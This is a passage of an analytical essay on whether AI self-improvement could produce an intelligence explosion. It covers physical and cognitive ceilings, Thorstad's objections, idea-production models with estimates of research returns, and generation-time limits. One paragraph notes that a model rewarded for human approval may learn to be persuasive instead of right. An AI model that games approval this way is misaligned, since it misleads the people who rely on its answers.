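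Other trade-offs come from the body. A wider pelvis would make it safer to give birth to babies with large heads, but it would also make walking on two legs less efficient. Evolution produced a compromise at which any further gain on one side would be outweighed by the loss on the other. But an engineer who removes the constraint changes where the best compromise lies, so the best that evolution could produce need not be the best possible.

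In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura replies to Kelly and Hoel that brains have to devote much of their capacity to staying alive, reproducing and getting on with other people, and that a machine could trade those abilities away for others. Kaura also points out that people who are good at one kind of problem are usually good at others. We would expect the opposite if improving one ability weakened the rest. Where two ways of thinking do conflict, software could switch between them, whereas a person whose excellent memory gets in the way of creativity can't turn it off.

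Drug trials and studies of unusual memories also compare only slightly different versions of one design. Yudkowsky made this point about differences in intelligence between people, and it applies equally to trade-offs. Measuring runners would show that sprinters make poor marathon runners, but not how fast a car can go.

### What held the brain back

Several of the brain's limits are easy to put into rough numbers.

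| Constraint | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 20 watts, a fifth of what the body uses at rest | Up to a gigawatt or more for the largest data centres |
| Size | About 1,350 cubic centimetres, with 86 billion neurons | Whole buildings |
| Birth | A newborn's brain is less than a third of adult size, and its head is already a tight fit | No equivalent |
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres per second, and often below 10 | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
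| Switching | A neuron fires at most several hundred times a second | A processor runs through billions of cycles a second |

These constraints interact. A bigger brain needs more energy, produces more heat and has to send signals further. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but Kaura notes that neurons in the cortex are already close to the size at which random openings of their ion channels make them misfire.

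Birth and skull size do not constrain a machine. Energy does, but the budget is vastly larger, since a gigawatt would power 50 million brains. Brains use energy very sparingly, though, so a data centre with that much power can't necessarily do the thinking of 50 million people. Distance also matters. A signal takes five microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, and in that time a two-gigahertz processor completes 10,000 cycles. Engineers therefore have to keep parts that communicate often close together, as evolution did. Even so, the signal crosses a kilometre of data centre in less than a hundredth of the time the brain's fastest signals take to travel 15 centimetres.

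Physics also limits how much a machine can compute. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a device running on 20 watts, roughly the brain's power use, could erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, a 20-watt machine could still perform about 7,000 times as many operations per second as the brain before it reached Landauer's limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go further. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per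 second, a limit nobody knows how to approach.

These figures leave enormous room for computation. They don't show how much intelligence the extra computation would buy.

### Ceilings below the limits of physics

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is mainly concerned with how fast self-improvement could go, but he also lists six kinds of ceiling that might stop it:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game in which the other side had a big enough advantage, and might find some predictions intractable.
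- There may be a limit to intelligence per unit of resource. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and it would take a very long time to reach many of the others.
- A type of hardware has limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- A type of algorithm has limits too, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the computing power it runs on.
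- Training data leaves things out, especially skills that people can't put into words and the context that they take for granted.
- The starting AI may have flaws that stop the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

Ord points out that an explosion could end much lower than the first of these, and that different explosions could end at different levels. Writers often assume that an explosion would end only at the first, and so they imagine its product as omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion could also end lower because larger and more complicated systems are harder to manage, as Good suggested in his note about brains with too many neurons.

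Chollet now defends a version of the first ceiling. In March 2026, he compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He sees intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and that efficiency has a maximum. He thinks that the best humans have not quite reached it and that machines will also have more speed and memory, but that people can get much of that benefit from tools.

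Some tasks leave no room above human ability. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful ten-year-old. On other tasks, the remaining room depends on how we measure it. Ord compares the percentage of answers a system gets right with the average time between its mistakes. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement, but it makes mistakes ten times rarer. In a task of 1,000 steps where any error is fatal, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Small gains in reliability could therefore make long projects possible that are out of reach today.

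Prediction is the ability most likely to have a ceiling close to the human level. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors keep doubling. If they double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise, and no amount of intelligence can replace those measurements. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think trained people are already near the limit at forecasting events such as elections. Kaj Sotala agrees that prediction has limits, but concludes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that they do little to restrict how capable AI could become. He expects AI could still improve substantially on human expertise, and might master subjects that are now too hard for people. The two positions are compatible, since an AI could be no better than people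 at predicting elections and far better at physics.

### Limits inherited from people

The last ceiling on Ord's list is the one that machines might inherit from humans. Developers train today's language models first on text that people wrote, and then partly on human judgements of the models' answers. If this process cannot make models more capable than the people they learn from, they would be poor starting points for an intelligence explosion, even if much better minds are possible.

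Pure imitation seems to hold a system back. When DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, it also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

Even a model that imitates people can sometimes do better than the individuals it copies. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a model that has learned to give the most common answer will be more accurate than any of them. The method fails when most people make the same mistake. Any ceiling set by human text would therefore be above the typical expert's ability, and it would be lowest where human errors are most alike.

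Text also contains much more than opinions. A table of experimental results records how the world behaved, whatever the experimenter believed, and a model that predicts such tables well has to learn something about the world. A model can also combine fields that no one person has time to master, as Claude did with number theory. But it can't learn from text what nobody wrote down. Cameras and sensors might capture some of this, such as the habits of a skilled glassmaker. For the rest, a machine would have to do its own experiments.

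Human judgement may be the harder limit to overcome. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on answers that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. Performance may plateau in fields where no such check exists. He adds that even unlimited computing power might not enable current designs to succeed there. If developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, it may learn to be persuasive instead of right, and more training will make this worse.

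How much this matters depends on whether human approval is the goal itself or only a stand-in for the goal. The audience decides whether a comedian is funny, but a doctor's opinion of a diagnosis is only evidence of what is wrong with the patient. A machine that learns from what later happened to patients can avoid inheriting the errors that doctors share, although those results may take years.

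## Does AI get harder to improve faster than it gets better at improving itself?

There may be plenty of room above human intelligence, but machines could still take centuries to reach it. Each advance makes an AI system a better researcher. It also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain are usually harder to find. Self-improvement speeds up if the system's skill grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Nick Bostrom expresses it as a fraction:

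rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If recalcitrance grows faster than optimisation power, superintelligence will take longer to arrive, but in economists' models, progress never completely stops.

### Thorstad's five objections

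In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that it would then grow as fast, or for as long, as an intelligence explosion requires. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20. Most advocates of the singularity hypothesis have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

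Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, starting with the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Very fast growth has often ended early. World population grew so quickly for much of the 20th century that, under a model published in 1960, it would have become infinite by 2026 if the trend had continued. In late 2026, it is a little over 8 billion.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. AIs doing research might cope better than people with the growing body of knowledge, but they would still run out of easy discoveries.

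His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and nothing can speed up the rest, the whole process gets only ten times faster. He adds that growth runs into physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are already only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would say they have. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

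This last finding depends partly on the choice of scale. Researchers rate chess and Go programs in Elo points, and Ord notes that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. Each 400-point gain multiplies those odds by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year, its Elo rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 78% a year. Anyone who prefers to measure progress by odds still has to show that this is the relevant scale for designing AI.

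Thorstad thinks that the usual arguments for an explosion are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A small difference in design capacity, he wrote, was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Bostrom suggested that developers could quickly improve a simulated brain by simplifying it, or an AI system by giving it the Library of Congress to read. Thorstad similarly replies that such improvements are plausible but might not continue long enough to cause an explosion.

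### How quickly research becomes less productive

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much harder research has become by tracking research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Many theories of economic growth assume that this ratio is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever. Bloom and his colleagues found that the ratio was falling in almost every area they studied.

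The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds, and at a similar rate for treatments that reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. Among individual companies, where the data are less reliable, it fell by an average of about 10% a year.

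Inventing new fields, as people did in moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors, has not offset the falling productivity of research within each field. Figures for the whole US economy include the new fields and show the same decline. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth in the economy has not risen with it, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

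Progress can stay steady even as research productivity falls. Transistor density grew about 35% a year for nearly half a century because the number of researchers grew enough to compensate. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so steeply for chips because effort was rising so steeply, since more researchers use up ideas faster. If AI can supply its own researchers, the pace of progress depends on how much each increase in their number adds.

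### Does science advance in a straight line?

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, made a stronger claim than the economists, that progress in any scientific field is roughly linear even when the resources devoted to it grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and grew about tenfold in 50 years during the 20th century. Yet he thought that physics had advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He described this as a general impression rather than a measurement.

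To explain it, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required. Researchers arrived one after another, each able to put in the same amount of effort, and chose the discoveries that brought the most impact. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, and that growing resources only make up for the fall.

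He then imagined an AI system that builds each discovery about AI into itself. Every discovery makes it faster, but each has less impact than the last by a constant factor. Its progress eventually falls towards zero unless people give it exponentially more computing power, and then it can advance linearly.

Like the gains in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, these impacts add up to a finite total, so the model has a built-in ceiling on what the AI can achieve. Chollet more or less says this when he calls the result intuitive for anyone who admits that there is only so much to discover about intelligence. He also acknowledges that progress could look exponential at first, and he tells readers to treat the model as something from a random blog.

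His own simulation does not support the constant factor either. If the third researcher's contribution had shrunk by the same factor as the second's, it would have been about 120 points instead of 246. The results fit a square root rule much better, with total impact growing as the square root of total effort. Starting from the first researcher's 801 points, this rule predicts 332 and 255 for the next two. Progress of this kind gets steadily harder, but it does not approach a limit until most of the discoveries have been made.

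Chollet repeated the claim about linear progress in his 2017 essay. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky broadly accepted it as a description of recent science, but he blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot". He also pointed out that one brain cannot hold all of a field's knowledge and that every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas software can be copied. Thorstad concedes that the burden of learning is one cause of falling research productivity, but not that it is the only one. The figures from Bloom and his colleagues cannot show how much of the decline comes from the researchers' limits and how much from the difficulty of the problems, because humans did all the research.

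Chollet had also denied that any complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant factor. Yudkowsky answered that world GDP is a counterexample. Similarly, Boaz Barak argued that science has accelerated because scientists use each advance to make further ones, for example by running physics simulations on computers that quantum physics helped them build. Chollet could reply that economies and sciences have needed ever more people and money to keep growing. But an economy produces many of those resources itself, so they are part of the feedback loop.

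The longest record of such a loop is human population. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. The loop weakened in the 20th century, when richer societies began having fewer children, which is why the forecast of an infinite population in 2026 failed. Thorstad takes the episode as a warning against projecting fast growth into the future. AI could restore the weakened link between better technology and more researchers, because a more efficient system can do more research on the same computers.

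Yudkowsky also cites the evolution of the brain as evidence. Although large brains have drawbacks, those of human ancestors kept growing for several million years. In his MIRI reply, he infers that extra brain tissue was bringing increasing returns, presumably because brains were also getting better at using it. But this is evidence about how bigger brains affected animals' chances of survival, and the difficulty of designing a better AI system could follow quite a different pattern.

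### A model of self-improvement

Economists usually analyse the race between effort and difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it like this:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. I is the research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The other two symbols matter most:

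- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep up exponential growth forever. If it is above 0, growth slows as the technology improves, unless research effort increases.

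The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. When λ is 1, r is the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much AI work a fixed amount of compute yields. Compute is the computing power available. Suppose that AI can already do research as well as people and now does all of it. The total research labour, L, is then compute multiplied by efficiency:

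L = C × A

Putting L in place of I gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Greater efficiency now raises the growth rate by supplying more research labour, but lowers it by leaving harder problems to solve. If compute stays fixed, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β (r > 1).

Holding compute fixed leaves out any help from new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that this case is interesting because better software might make AI much more capable on existing chips. These gains wouldn't depend on whether AI could build better chips quickly enough, which sceptics often question.

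Suppose compute is fixed, AI researchers lose nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1), and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Every doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. How long each later doubling takes depends on how much more work it requires than the one before.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings |
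|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 71% as long | About 40 months |
| 1 | Twice as much | The same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Four times as much | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, the doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on. In theory, infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. Ideas get harder to find at every step, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns to research are therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. Thorstad does not claim otherwise, and treats them as one of several reasons to doubt that an explosion will happen.

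At r = 1, the extra workers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. At r = 0.5, it grows by the same amount every year, which is the linear progress Chollet described. The square-root rule in his simulation also corresponds to r = 0.5, because four times the effort brings twice the impact. If r is 0.5 for AI research, a self-improving system would keep improving, but it would need more than a thousand years to become a thousand times more efficient.

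If researchers do get in one another's way, acceleration still starts at r = 1, but it is more gradual. With r = 2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 75 months instead of 41.

Defining A as efficiency avoids the question of how to measure intelligence. Ord points out that the model therefore describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence itself. The explosion could produce an enormous number of AI researchers, none of them better than a good human one. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. He adds that researchers still need to model an actual intelligence explosion.

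### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of research effort. For Moore's law, chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 6.8%, so r was about 5. That is far above the threshold, even though Thorstad uses Moore's law as a prime example of declining research productivity. In the US economy as a whole, where ideas also became harder to find, productivity grew by only one or two per cent a year while research effort grew by 4.3%, so r was below 0.5.

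Software is the closest comparison for a loop with fixed compute. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.825 for computer chess, using the history of the Stockfish program. Their other estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision, from 0.5 to 3.7 for reinforcement learning, and from 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best way to use limited resources. SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, are the only case where the whole interval is above 1, running from about 1.3 to 6.9.

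These ranges are wide mainly because it is hard to know what to measure. The research effort behind a chess program could be the few people who work on it, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The choice matters a lot in a young field, where the smaller group often grows much faster than the larger one. Researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, so counting only people may attribute to them gains that came from better machines. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

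*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 1.25 as its central value for software, based on this work. It includes about a factor of ten of uncertainty in how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easily enough to put r above or below 1.

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used the same estimates in a reply to Thorstad. They defend a weaker version of the Singularity hypothesis that requires less extreme growth. They also present evidence of rapid progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when self-improvement would accelerate. Like the model above, theirs compares the growing supply of AI researchers with the growing difficulty of research.

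A reader of the draft found problems with its figures. The draft gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, but the reader found a central estimate of 1.077 in the original table. One interval began at 0.082 instead of 0.82. The reader also asked whether the draft could use values of β from a differently constructed statistical model. Kirk-Giannini corrected the misplaced decimal point. He explained that he had meant to use the simplest estimates throughout, partly because he was suspicious of the more complicated ones, but in one place had used 1.58 from the complicated method instead of 1.66 from the simple one.

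None of these corrections moves a central estimate below 1. But the figures of 1.51 and 1.077, which come from the same history of research, imply very different speeds. In the worked example, all the doublings would take less than five years if r = 1.51, and more than 20 if r = 1.077.

### Are copies of one AI as good as a team?

The same reader objected to the assumption that doubling the effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers. A chatbot's accuracy tends to rise only linearly as its computing time rises exponentially. Two copies of one system also lack the different training, backgrounds and ideas that two people bring. The reader thought a company that replaced all its engineers with copies of one person would become a "groupthink factory" with the same blind spots everywhere.

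Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could work on different problems at the same time, so the accuracy of a single answer is the wrong comparison. He imagined a talented engineer called Ava and a machine that could duplicate her. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones, as engineers do. A company that keeps hiring also has to settle for less talented people, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original. He concluded that the number of effective researchers would grow roughly in proportion to compute.

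The reader accepted that a few copies of Ava would be worth about as much as the same number of engineers, but expected diminishing returns as the number rose. Even a modest loss could matter. If doubling efficiency increases useful research labour by only 74% instead of 100%, acceleration requires r to be above 1.25, the central value in *GATE*. The estimates of r come from human researchers, who differ from one another, so they may already be too high for a workforce of copies. Developers could try to reduce the problem by training several different systems, but each would require compute.

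### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter generations

In the model above, research improves AI continuously. In practice, developers design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Generation time is the time from when an AI starts work to when its improved successor does. Ord shows that this delay greatly changes the conditions for an explosion.

He begins by separating two kinds of growth that the standard model treats as one. In that model, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity by a definite date. Other equations allow something in between. If each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, for example, then:

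dA/dt = k × A × log A

A now grows doubly exponentially. It might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, with twice as many zeros each year. This is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did much to popularise the Singularity, preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

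When improvement comes in steps, growth to infinity becomes much harder to achieve. If every generation takes at least a day, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. No gain per generation, however large, can then make A infinite by that date. Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if:

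- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, so infinitely many generations fit into a limited time, and
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite, so the improvements have no upper limit.

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. The first is named after the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many stages, each shorter than the last.

Infinitely many generations of AI can fit into a finite time only if the generations shorten quickly enough. Suppose the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4, and the nth 12/n. A million generations would take about 14 years, and the last would take only half a minute. But the total time would keep growing without limit, so infinitely many generations would never be completed. If the nth generation took 12/n² months instead, infinitely many would fit into about 20 months.

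Very large improvements cannot make up for generations that shorten too slowly. Ord notes that if the nth generation takes time 1/n, growth does not become infinite even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If generation times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, growth becomes infinite even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. In the example where computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, the generations shorten fast enough and the improvements are large enough for infinite growth, because each doubling also halves the time until the next.

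Doubling time can hide this difference. A system that improves a thousandfold once a year has a doubling time of about five weeks, although its generation time is a year. Doubling time can shrink towards zero just because each generation brings a larger gain than the last. Growth would still be faster than exponential, and Ord thinks we should expect this if each improvement helps produce later ones and generation time cannot approach zero.

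### A floor on generation time

Ord considers it very unlikely that developers could make generation times arbitrarily short. Each way of improving AI seems to need some minimum amount of time. Some take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Finding a better way to train a model from scratch takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, in seconds. But changes to the scaffold are only a small part of AI research, and they would probably soon stop helping without changes to the model.

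If generation time reaches a minimum and each generation improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord thinks an explosion might then go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at the start. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches one of the limits on its capability.

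Such a floor would rule out infinity but might not make much difference to what people experience. In the worked example with r = 2, suppose that each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least three months. The first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, as before, and every later one takes three months. A thousandfold improvement then takes about 49 months instead of 40. After that, efficiency grows 16-fold every year until it meets another limit. If the shortest possible generation were a year, the doublings would not speed up, and the same improvement would take ten years.

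Very rapid change also doesn't require an explosion in the mathematical sense. Ord gives the example of AI research that runs ten times as fast. Progress follows a curve of the same shape, but each year brings what would have taken a decade.

### What measurements can show

Ord argues that measuring whether AI research is accelerating cannot settle whether an explosion is coming without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on everything that happens along the way. A system could show weak returns for years and then much stronger ones, or strong returns that later fade. Measuring r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, and below 1 is evidence against, but neither is conclusive.

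Even a steadily rising growth rate would not be enough for intelligence to become infinite in a finite time. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. This is faster than exponential, but still finite at every date.

Thorstad made much the same point against Chalmers when he objected that Turing's success was a single observation from one moment in history. The point also applies to sceptics, because the fall in research productivity over the past century does not establish what will happen when AI does the research, just as a few years of rapid progress are not proof that the pace will continue.

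Estimates of r for software make the problem worse, because most are close to 1 or have wide intervals around it. When r is near 1, a small measurement error can change the prediction from a gradual slowdown to an explosion. Ord therefore recommends also looking at other evidence, including whether returns are rising or falling over time, and how quickly and how far generation time can shrink. Generation time is easier to observe than intelligence, and he suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the two slowest stages of training.

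## Do people or computing power hold back AI research?

The condition that r must be above 1 applies once AI does all the research. In late 2026 people still do part of it, so human cognition could slow self-improvement if an essential step still needs a person, even when the machines are fast. Compute is a separate limit, because every idea needs it for testing, whoever thought of the idea. Smarter researchers could ease a compute shortage only by learning more from each experiment.

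### What people still do

Many AI researchers no longer write much code themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly use them to write tests and check the code too.

AI has started to take over larger pieces of work too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work, and that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. Anthropic added that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement,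 in which an AI designs its own successor without human help. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates all the models in that family below its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

These reports don't show how much faster research has become. OpenAI's researchers more than doubled the amount of text they got from AI when GPT-5.6 arrived, but more text doesn't necessarily mean more progress. A few per cent of decisions can also matter a great deal if they settle what the company trains for the next six months. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that AI's contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that companies tend to report their successes. Measuring the capabilities of finished models avoids this bias, but the results come late and don't separate AI's contribution from those of people and compute.

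### The slower of two kinds of progress

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

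To speed up research greatly, AI has to become both capable of more tasks and more efficient. If it can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. Its total research effort cannot exceed that of 2,000 people, however many tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the research is still limited by how fast people do theirs.

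Thorstad's example of a process that is nine-tenths instantaneous, yet only ten times faster, is an extreme case of this waiting. It assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli's central assumption is less strict. Let L be the research effort that people could supply alone, α the share of tasks AI can do, and σ the ease with which work on one task can make up for work on another. With unlimited AI labour, the most research effort a company could get is:

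L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. Thorstad's example corresponds to a σ of 0.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research effort if σ = 0 | Maximum research effort if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the human level | About 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

People still limit research in every row, but that limit rises steeply as their share of the work shrinks. Research can keep accelerating only if that share falls fast enough and AI labour grows fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a measure of returns to research, like r, that must be above 1.

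Estimating the returns to capability is difficult because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, but has released only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon of the best models on METR's software and research tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in these tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only 46% of the growth in the horizon, because the rest came from more training compute.

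The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At the central value, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling in the table about 11-fold. This estimate holds only if the tasks AI cannot do are the long ones. An experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to decide which of two projects is worth a year's work, and a model that can complete month-long programming tasks may still decide badly. If the remaining human tasks are hard for AI for reasons other than length, 3.45 is too high.

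Efficiency is closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at the leading companies grow almost 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Reducing that return by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a plausible range. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. Only capability grew fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, much of which is poor. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which makes the cost of running AI researchers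 a more likely limit than the tasks only people can do.

Most of the uncertainty comes from one input, the growth rate of efficiency. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of growth rates led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli combined four published estimates of that rate. One, based on the prices of running openly available models, implies efficiency more than triples each year. Two others, based on the compute needed to train language and vision models, imply it doubles every eight or nine months. The fourth is only about 9% a year.

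The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without later innovations. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depended on using more compute. Only the remaining factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. This matters for an explosion on existing chips because some new methods may help only in training runs larger than the company can carry out.

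In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how an algorithm can help more at larger scale. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might improve efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson agrees that such methods make an explosion less likely, but he expects the effect to be small. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time, so most of the gain they measure should also be available on the chips they already have. He asks them to publish the data that would settle this.

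Efficiency can also come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. AI might be able to take over selecting and cleaning text, but the public web has already been collected. The experiments used far less compute than training a leading model does, so the relative gains from data and methods may differ at the largest companies.

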